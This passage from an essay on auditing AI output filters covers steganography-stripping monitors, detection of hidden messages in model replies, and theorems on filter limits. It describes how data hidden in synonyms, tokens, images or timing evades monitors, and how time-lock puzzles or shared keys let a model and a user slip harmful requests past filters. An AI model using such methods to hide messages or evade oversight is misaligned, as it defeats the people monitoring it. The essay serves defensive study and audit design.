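A separate part of the monitor handles pictures and recordings. In pictures, it rounds each colour value, changing it by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. Viewers won't notice the change, but it destroys data hidden in the finest variations of colour. In recordings, it removes frequencies that people can't hear and tones too quiet to notice.

Coarser rounding would remove more hidden data but start to visibly damage the picture. Removing hidden data from audible sound is harder still, because its carrier shares the same frequency range as speech and music. Metere argues that no classifier can reliably distinguish genuine audio from data encoded as sound, and uses signatures instead.

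When the system starts, it fixes a list of trusted keys and permitted kinds of media, such as charts or synthetic speech. A trusted program uses a cryptographic key to sign each file it makes. The monitor checks that the signature is valid, that it belongs to this exact file, and that the file is of a permitted kind. It lets files that pass all three checks through unchanged and scrambles everything else.

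A signature shows which program made a file, not what is in it. If a trusted image generator draws a legible page of forbidden instructions, the page will pass the signature check. An attacker who takes over a program that can sign files can have any file signed until the program restarts. Signing protects against hidden data from untrusted sources, but a provider would still need a content filter for the pictures themselves.

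### Measuring what remains

Gligor notes that a designer can estimate a channel's capacity on paper, but testing a defence always requires measuring the finished system. To test the monitor, Metere wrote 15 programs that hide data in text, images, sound or the timing of messages, and matching programs that try to recover it. The mutual information between the bits sent and the bits recovered measures how much gets through.

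A simpler method would calculate capacity from the share of bits the receiver gets right. However, a receiver who guesses 1,000 bits at random might get 520 right by luck, and the formula would then report about 0.001 bits of capacity for a channel that carries nothing. Measuring mutual information from a sample also tends to give too high a figure, so Metere subtracts a standard correction:

$$\hat I = \max\left(0,\; I_{\text{sample}} - \frac{(r-1)(c-1)}{2N\ln 2}\right).$$

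Here $N$ is the number of bits tested, and $r$ and $c$ are the numbers of different values sent and recovered. If the receiver always gets the same value, the result is exactly zero.

With every stage enforcing its decisions, the measured capacity fell to zero for 14 of the 15 programs. The exception hid data in the average brightness of each picture in a series. Giving every picture the same average brightness would close this channel but ruin the pictures, so the monitor rounds each average to one of eight levels. Each picture can then carry at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits through this channel, and the ledger limits the total across many pictures.

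The default settings protect much less. Only the stages that do no visible damage, mainly the canonicaliser, act from the first day. The others just record what they would have done, so that an operator can see how they would affect normal traffic before turning them on. In this mode, four of the text channels kept their full capacity, although the monitor flagged every message that used them.

Rounding the times at which messages are sent still left about a fifth of the timing channel's capacity. Sending messages at a constant rate closed the channel, but an agent responds more slowly when it must wait for its next slot.

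Metere works for Enclawed, the company that builds the system, and wrote both the defences and the programs that tested them. The zeros apply to those programs, and a sender using another method might do better. The benchmark contains only messages with hidden data, so it can't measure the false-alarm rate for ordinary messages. It also leaves out the language-model rewriter, whose results vary from run to run. Interactive buttons and message metadata don't pass through the text monitor, so an operator would need separate checks for those.

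### Detection and protection

Metere's default settings flagged messages without stopping them. Dimgba and Williams studied a case where a defence can stop hidden messages but rarely does, because its detector misses most of them.

Researchers collected replies from two open models and made versions with messages hidden in the choice of synonyms, the model's choice of tokens, or invisible characters. A smaller model could destroy the first two kinds of message by rewriting the reply, and a simple program deleted the invisible characters. For 104 replies that could carry all three kinds, the researchers compared applying these treatments to every reply with applying them only to replies a detector had flagged.

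| Result, out of 104 replies | Every reply treated | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym messages stopped | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Token-choice messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Invisible-character messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Replies without a message rewritten | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The rewriter destroyed almost every synonym message it received, but the cautious detector sent it only one of 104, so a better rewriter would have made no difference to the rest. The detector's overall score also obscured its weakness on synonyms. It scored 0.90 across all three kinds of message but only 0.73 on synonyms (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

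The sensitive detector stopped many more messages, but it rewrote a third of the harmless replies. In the experiment, three-quarters of replies contained a hidden message. If only one in 10,000 did, the same detector would rewrite about 3,400 harmless replies for each one that contained a message. An automated comparison found the rewritten replies close in meaning to the originals, but it used the same model that did the rewriting and couldn't verify that every fact or line of code had survived.

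Uneven protection also gives a sender a reason to switch channels. In a smaller test with 48 replies, a sender that switched after each failure delivered 19 bits in the final round, compared with 10 for a sender that never switched. This gain came from only a few replies and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The synonym messages were also only one to four bits long. The results are therefore better evidence about the gap between detecting a message and stopping it than about how much data a determined sender could move.

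A two-stage filter for restricted content can have the same gap if its first stage can't read the output form. A provider that tests only the second stage will miss the gap, so the test has to cover both stages in sequence.

### Keeping watch

Gligor's third response is to leave the channel open and record its use. The Orange Book requires a system to be capable of this but doesn't require anyone to turn it on, which weakens the deterrent.

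Auditing a classic covert channel is difficult because the same operation can be an innocent request or part of a signal. Even an auditor who recognises the signal usually can't tell from the records what was leaked, because the sender may have encrypted it. An AI provider is in a better position when a user asks for restricted content. The user has to be able to read the answer, so a reviewer with a copy can usually read it too.

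The provider must keep that copy in its original form. A transcript won't help a reviewer investigate an imitated voice, and the source code of a web page may not show what appeared on the screen. These records can contain private conversations, so the provider also has to protect them.

Deterrence works best on people who have something to lose. OpenAI applies the same review and enforcement to GPT-Live as to its text models, so a user who misuses voice can face the same sanctions. Since the end of July 2026, OpenAI has also watermarked supported GPT-Live audio so that people can check whether a recording came from its system. But an agent that follows a planted instruction has no account to lose, and the attacker may have no connection to the account holder. Auditing can then reveal the leak and help limit further damage, but it probably won't deter anyone.

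### Can any filter catch everything?

Rice's theorem rules out a perfect filter for programs in general. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits of a different kind on filtering a language model's prompts and outputs.

Their main result concerns a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model it protects. The filter's developer can try prompts on the model and observe the answers but can't examine its weights. The filter must accept nearly all innocent prompts, since otherwise it could block everything. The theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no such filter can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

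The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that take a long time to solve, even with many computers working at once. In the best-known version, published in 1996, the solver has to calculate

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the product of two large secret primes, $p$ and $q$. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to square $r$ over and over, $t$ times, and each step needs the result of the one before. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can first calculate the much smaller exponent $e = 2^t \bmod (p-1)(q-1)$. Raising $r$ to the power $e$ gives the same answer. If $t$ is a billion, this shortcut reduces a billion steps to a few thousand.

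In the proof, a harmful request is hidden in a prompt and locked by such a puzzle. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the request. A filter that has to finish much sooner can't solve it, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. Large quantum computers could break this version of the puzzle, but cryptographers have proposed others that they expect to withstand quantum attacks.

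Ball and colleagues also prove stronger results for a model that cooperates with a malicious user. If the two share a secret key, for example, the filter fails even when it has more computing time than the model, as long as it can't break standard cryptography. Another theorem extends the limits to some filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

The theorem about outputs also covers filters that run longer than the model. According to the theorem, for any model there exist a second model and a standard of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. Neither the filter nor the model can consult the standard of harm while running. We can think of this standard as the consequences an output would have in the world, such as the unforeseeable effects of a long business plan.

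This last condition makes the output theorem much less relevant to legible instructions. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is easy to build if it's easy to judge whether an output is harmful. A drawn recipe is useful only if a person can read it, so a filter that reads as well as that person and understands the subject can in principle recognise it. This kind of route is unwatched because the provider hasn't built or connected such a filter. The theorem is more worrying for hidden messages and for plans whose harm becomes clear only later.

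One objection to the prompt theorem is that it describes a worst case. It proves that some models defeat every fast filter, not that ordinary models do, and the model in the proof has to look for a locked request and solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues accept that this behaviour is contrived, but answer that flaws in cryptography have often seemed artificial before someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum that stole more than $60 million. The example is a good reason not to call a filter provably safe, but a provider needs measurements to know how often a real filter fails.

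A second reply is to use a filter as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues object that a provider with a trustworthy model that capable could use it to answer the questions instead. I think this objection is too quick, because a provider may trust a model to classify text without trusting it to act as an agent, and the two models may fail on different inputs. The practical obstacle is that running a second model of similar size on every request could roughly double the computing bill. A two-stage filter cuts that bill but puts a weaker filter first.

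The provider can also read the model's activations or change its training, while the filter in the theorem can do neither. The result therefore applies more directly to a company that adds an outside filter to someone else's model than to a developer that builds safeguards into its own.

The remaining response is to combine several layers of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes using model alignment, isolated environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring together. The theorem still applies if another external filter is added, but isolating an agent from the internet limits what it can do even when every filter misses the problem.

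Layered checks help most when they miss different things. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0 in instant mode, the prompt check missed 22.8% of forbidden images and the picture check missed 12.7%. Both checks missed 3.9% of the images, compared with the 2.9% expected if their failures were independent, so the second check added nearly as much protection as an independent one would have. But checks that can't read drawn text will all miss the same instructions, no matter how many checks the provider adds.

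## What an audit at each release would require

To find a gap that every layer shares, someone has to test the filters against each output form and retest them when the product changes. In the 1980s, computer vendors seeking a high security rating had to do something similar for covert channels.

### The Orange Book classes and SC-31

The Orange Book graded systems in four divisions, from D at the bottom to A at the top. It required covert channel analysis starting at class B2, and the two higher classes added further requirements for that analysis.

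| Class | What the vendor had to do |
|---|---|
| B2 | Search thoroughly for storage channels, determine the maximum capacity of each, and enable the system to record their use. Document the results, the trade-offs in restricting the channels, and tests of the restrictions. |
| B3 | Do the same for timing channels, in which one program signals by changing how long another has to wait. |
| A1 | Use formal methods, such as noninterference analysis. |

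Gligor adds that the vendor's evidence is credible only if independent evaluators can repeat the analysis from the same manuals and source code and find the same channels. The vendor should also separate potential channels from real ones and justify any channel whose use the system can't record. At A1, analysing the formal specification may not be enough, because some channels exist only in the code.

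Gligor leaves the decision about how much leakage is acceptable to the accreditors who approve a system for use in a particular setting, not to the vendor. A channel of 1,000 bits per second or more may be tolerable on a B2 system that handles only Secret and Top Secret files and can't leak anything below the Secret level. On a system with a wider range of files and users, the same channel could be a serious threat.

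The knowledge needed to audit an AI product is similarly split between two parties. The company that trains the model knows most about what it can produce, and the developer who builds an app around it decides what appears on the user's screen.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a version of the old requirement in its catalogue of security controls, as *SC-31*. An organisation that adopts SC-31 must identify possible covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. Three optional additions cover testing some of the channels to see which are exploitable, reducing their bandwidth to a chosen limit, and measuring it while the system is in use. However, SC-31 isn't in NIST's baseline sets of controls for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, so an organisation that follows only those doesn't have to do the analysis.

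NIST is also writing overlays, which adapt the catalogue to AI. In January, NIST (2026) released an outline for predictive AI, with machine maintenance and job applicant screening as examples. The outline doesn't list SC-31, although NIST calls the list of controls incomplete. NIST does propose output filtering, and recommends scanning for vulnerabilities at deployment, at regular intervals, and after significant changes to the model or its pipeline. The outline therefore includes a filter and occasions for retesting, but no control specifically for listing the routes the filter has to cover.

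SC-31 would matter more for generative AI and agents. NIST plans overlays for both, but in October 2026 the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still offered only the outline for predictive AI. (The title follows a September executive order that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

### A procedure for AI products

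A channel audit for an AI product could combine these requirements with the tests described in earlier sections. It would start whenever the provider planned to release a new model, add an output form or a tool, or change what an app displays. The steps would be:

1. List every output form, using the running product as well as its documentation. Include outputs that nobody thinks of as answers, such as file names, error messages and the replies from tools.
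2. Fill in the matrix of who can read each form and what each filter takes in.
3. Use harmless text, such as the bread recipe, to find out which gaps are real channels.
4. For each area of the policy, run forbidden outputs in each form through the filters and count the misses. Run harmless outputs through the filters too, and count the false alarms.
5. Estimate how much usable restricted content a user could get from one request.
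6. Decide whether to close, narrow, watch or accept each channel, and name the person responsible.
7. Publish a record of the results, including which versions of the model and filters the testers used.
8. Repeat the affected steps after any later change.

Testing a filter requires a supply of forbidden outputs, and a model that refuses well produces few of them. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0 in thinking mode, only 6.7% of the pictures broke the rules. At that rate, collecting 300 forbidden pictures would take about 4,500 attempts.

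OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) handles a similar problem in capability tests by using a version of the model that almost never refuses. Testers could use such a version to produce forbidden outputs for testing the filters, then test the ordinary product as a whole, refusals included. They would have to store the outputs securely. For the most dangerous subjects, a harmless stand-in might be better.

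Suppose the developer of the imaginary assistant in the worked matrix has since added a filter that reads instructions in pictures. The record for that combination of policy and output form might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and output form | Instructions for crimes; images |
| Who can see the output | The user |
| What the filter takes in | The request and the finished picture |
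| Legibility | A second person recovered 58 of 60 steps and quantities from test recipes |
| Capacity | About 3,000 bits per picture |
| Forbidden pictures missed | 0 of 300 |
| Harmless pictures blocked | 6 of 3,000 |
| Decision | Keep the feature, but hold each picture until the filter has finished |
| Repeat the tests if | The image generator, the filter or the maximum picture size changes |

An outside evaluator could challenge any line of this record, for instance by asking how many of the 300 forbidden pictures were diagrams.

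### The rule of three

If the provider's policy has 12 areas and its product has 8 output forms, the audit has 12 × 8 = 96 cells. The number of tests in each cell depends on how low a miss rate the provider wants to demonstrate.

If a filter misses a fraction $p$ of forbidden outputs, the chance that it catches all of $n$ independent test cases is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a miss rate of $p$ with 95% confidence, the provider needs enough tests to bring that chance down to 5%:

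$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After $n$ tests without a failure, the true failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For a limit of 1%, each cell needs about 300 tests without a miss, or 28,800 for the whole audit.

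Some published safety tests are far smaller. OpenAI reported that none of its extremism prompts led Images 2.5 to produce a forbidden image, but the percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts. If the set was that small, the true failure rate on such prompts could be as high as 7%. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent passed all eight manual tests of whether it would share sensitive data by mistake. Eight passes can't rule out a failure rate of 31%. OpenAI deliberately chose tasks where this mistake was likely, though, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

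Requiring a perfect score in every cell would fail some very good filters. A filter that misses one forbidden output in a thousand has a 26% chance of missing at least one in 300 tests. If every filter were that good, about 25 of the 96 cells would still fail. The provider could instead plan 473 tests per cell and allow one miss, which supports the same 1% limit but raises the total to about 45,000 tests.

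Producing 28,800 outputs costs a large company very little. OpenAI's users create four billion images a week, which is more than 28,800 every five seconds. Judging the outputs costs much more. If an expert spent five minutes on each, judging them all would take 2,400 hours, or more than a year for one full-time employee. An automated grader is much faster, but if it misjudges 2% of outputs, a provider can't use it to establish a miss rate below 1% unless people check its work.

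The limit on false alarms has to be stricter because nearly all traffic is harmless. To show that the filters block fewer than one in a thousand harmless outputs, the provider needs about 3,000 tests without a false alarm. It doesn't need to repeat them for each policy area, since it can run each harmless output through all the filters at once. Eight output forms would therefore need about 24,000 harmless examples, many of which could come from ordinary use if users have agreed to it.

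Later audits can be smaller if the model is unchanged. A new output form adds 12 cells, or 3,600 tests for misses, and a new policy area adds 8 cells, or 2,400 tests. A new model requires retesting all 96 cells, because training may have changed any of its skills. The provider can skip cells that the capacity estimate rules out, such as written instructions in a date field.

### Why the bound is optimistic

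The rule of three assumes that each test is an independent draw from the outputs the filter will face in use. A test set made by rewording 30 basic requests ten times each has 300 entries, but if the filter treats every version of a request alike, the set provides only 30 independent tests. A perfect score would then support an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate, not 1%.

People who want forbidden content try again after a failure and tell others what worked, so their attempts aren't a random sample. If a filter missed exactly 1% of forbidden outputs, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and someone who learned from each failure would have a higher chance. For similar reasons, OpenAI treats any one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model.

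Repeated attempts show up in the provider's records, so reviewing accounts can catch some of the misuse that the test doesn't represent. The audit record should still describe the 1% as a result on a particular test set. OpenAI, for example, says its Images 2.5 results apply to a fixed set of prompts and the configurations it tested.

### SafeAudit and the missing test cases

More tests don't help much if they all cover the same failures. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for unsafe behaviour that existing tests of AI agents miss. Their method, SafeAudit, starts from a list of the agent's tools. A language model generates sequences of tool calls that a real user might need and identifies where each could go wrong. For example, an agent might choose between two matching search results without asking, or fail to check that a payment went through. The model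 then turns each of these cases into specific requests from different kinds of users, most with no harmful intent.

In one case, the agent had to reply to an email about an invoice and use the payment link from the same email. It replied to the right email but took the link from another one, which may have been malicious.

Measuring whether such a case is new is the difficult part. For each test case in an existing benchmark, Chen and colleagues have a language model write a rule that would prevent the unsafe behaviour. They keep a small set of these rules that together prevent all the unsafe behaviour in the benchmark. They then add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time, rerunning the new cases that are still unsafe after each addition. The uncovered rate is the share of all new cases that remain unsafe after the last rule is added.

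The researchers applied this to four environments, such as email and online shopping, from each of three benchmarks. They generated 500 cases for each environment and concluded that existing benchmarks do not cover more than 20% of unsafe patterns. They also tested five stronger models in five environments from one benchmark. The results varied widely by environment and by the model running the agent.

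| Model running the agent | Environments | Lowest uncovered rate | Highest uncovered rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 12.8% | 78.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12 | 5.6% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10.2% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 | 27.8% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 19.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 19.8% | 33.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 10.8% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 6.6% | 13.4% |

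A benchmark contains the same cases whichever model runs the agent, so gaps in the benchmark can't fully explain the uncovered rate. A case can stay unsafe because no rule covers it or because the model failed to follow a rule that does. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rates partly to its skill at applying the rules to new situations.

The researchers also checked more directly whether the remaining cases were new by comparing what went wrong, at which step and in what situation. In most environments, more than half of the unsafe cases SafeAudit found matched nothing in the original benchmark. The others matched something, so the uncovered rate overstates how much is missing. They put the share of novel patterns at about 11%.

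The headline figure also depends on which model labels the agents' actions. The one used for that figure is right 91.5% of the time. Replacing it with GPT-4.1 lowered the uncovered rate from 56.4% to 45.8% in one email environment but raised it in a banking environment.

The uncovered rate is a share of the cases SafeAudit generated. Nobody can count all the unsafe things an agent might do, so the result doesn't show that existing tests miss a fifth of them. The rate rose as the researchers generated more cases and then levelled off, but that may only mean the generator had stopped producing new kinds of cases.

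SafeAudit tests for harmful actions, not restricted content that gets past a filter. Its test-generation method would still suit a channel audit, because the provider has a list of tools before launch and can work out which sequences of calls would show text to a user. In the earlier calendar example, this could find the link between saving an event and displaying it.

### What triggers a review today

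OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold not addressed by its existing safeguards report. Examples include every frontier model it plans to release and significant new features that mean the earlier reports on an existing model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply.

This clause could cover a new output form on an unchanged model, but only if someone at OpenAI judges the feature significant and thinks it could plausibly lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In unclear cases, an internal Safety Advisory Group decides. Legible text in pictures might qualify because of the biological risk. A display feature that exposed individual users' private data almost certainly wouldn't.

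The order of these steps is a problem when the old safeguard was accidental. A safety team may need to test a new output form to find out what the model can express in it, but the framework requires the test only after someone has judged the danger. A channel audit would start from the product change instead.

One kind of safeguard in the framework depends on having a complete list of the model's output channels. OpenAI may argue that a misaligned model can't cause severe harm because it lacks access to the channels it would need. A product team can invalidate that argument by adding a new channel.

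ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025 with a browser and a terminal, shows how thorough a review of new tools can be. OpenAI took the precaution of treating it as having high capability in biology, tested whether it resisted planted instructions, limited the terminal's network access and turned off ChatGPT's memory. But the launch also introduced a new model, so it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if it gave the same tools to an existing model.

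The framework is likely to change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra came close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI still linked to the 2025 version in September, when it announced that Astra had met the threshold.

Legal requirements cover some of the same ground. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework uses a lower threshold for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. But it covers only models that meet the legal definitions, which depend partly on the computing power used in training.

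Under this framework, OpenAI tests covered models before deployment and may reassess their risks afterwards. It also records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. A provider could list a new output form as one of those conditions, so its safety team would know in advance that the form requires a new assessment.

Both laws also address output forms directly. As enacted in 2025, SB 53 requires developers to list the output modalities (such as text, images or speech) of a new or substantially modified frontier model. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to document the modality and format of outputs and keep that record current. These records could show that a model has gained an output form, but they wouldn't show whether any filter can read it. They might also miss a new display feature in an app,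 because the feature wouldn't change the model's own outputs.

### Cost, delay and over-blocking

Companies release products too often to repeat a full audit by hand each time. OpenAI released Images 2.6 eight weeks after Images 2.5. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI already handles faster releases with automated tests, and it occasionally runs deeper studies to check that those tests are sound. A channel audit could work the same way, with experts writing and checking the test cases while software runs most of them.

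A large provider can probably afford the computing. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, and a company that accepts a recurring expense of that size can probably pay for tens of thousands of test outputs per release. A small developer may find even 3,600 tests too many, but it can use its model supplier's results or leave untested output forms switched off.

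An audit would need to measure false alarms as well as misses, because otherwise a filter could score well by blocking too much. The provider would still have to choose how much of each error to accept, and the limit on misses should depend on the harm a miss could do, rather than being 1% for everything. For weapons instructions, a provider might want a miss rate below 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 tests per cell to check. For mild insults, it might accept 5%, which takes about 60. Different limits would concentrate testing on the most harmful content and let the provider use less strict filters elsewhere.

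### Publishing a list of weak routes

A complete public record would show which output forms the filters can't read. OpenAI withheld details of the attacks on ChatGPT agent to avoid "providing a roadmap for future attackers". Its Preparedness Framework also allows it to redact published results for safety reasons.

The provider could give the full record to outside evaluators and publish a shorter version. The public version could include the output forms and policy areas tested, the number of tests, the number of channels still open and when the provider expects to close them. It wouldn't need to identify the open channels or include examples. After closing a channel, the provider could publish the details, much as the researchers who tested DNA screening distributed a patch before publishing their results.

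Keeping weak results private to the provider also has drawbacks, because customers can't take precautions and the provider has less reason to fix the problem. Outside evaluators therefore need enough independence to object when a channel stays open for too long.

### Channels missing from the inventory

An audit can't test an output form that nobody has listed, and a finished audit may make people overconfident. Having two teams list the outputs independently helps a little. If one team finds five that the other missed, the provider has good reason to think that others remain. Matching lists are weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because both teams may have overlooked the same output form.

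When a user, researcher or incident reveals a new form, the provider can also add it to the inventory and check its other products for it. Filtering the training data would also help. The published record should list the forms the testers covered, so that readers don't take a failure to find open channels as proof that none exist.

### Open-weight models

Users of an open-weight model can leave out its filters, so the developer learns very little about what they can obtain by testing those filters. They can also retrain the model or connect it to new tools, so the developer can't repeat the audit after every change.

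The developer can still test what the model knows and which output forms it can use, with no filters and with its refusals removed as far as possible. It has to do this before release because it can't recall the weights afterwards. OpenAI lists releasing weights among the changes that can trigger a new review, and says its tests may need to include further training when people will have access to the weights. If a model can draw dangerous instructions under those conditions, a note about the recommended filters won't remove that ability, and the developer has to decide whether to release the weights at all.

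A company that hosts an open-weight model for the public controls the filters and the app, so it can audit its own product just as the provider of a closed model would.
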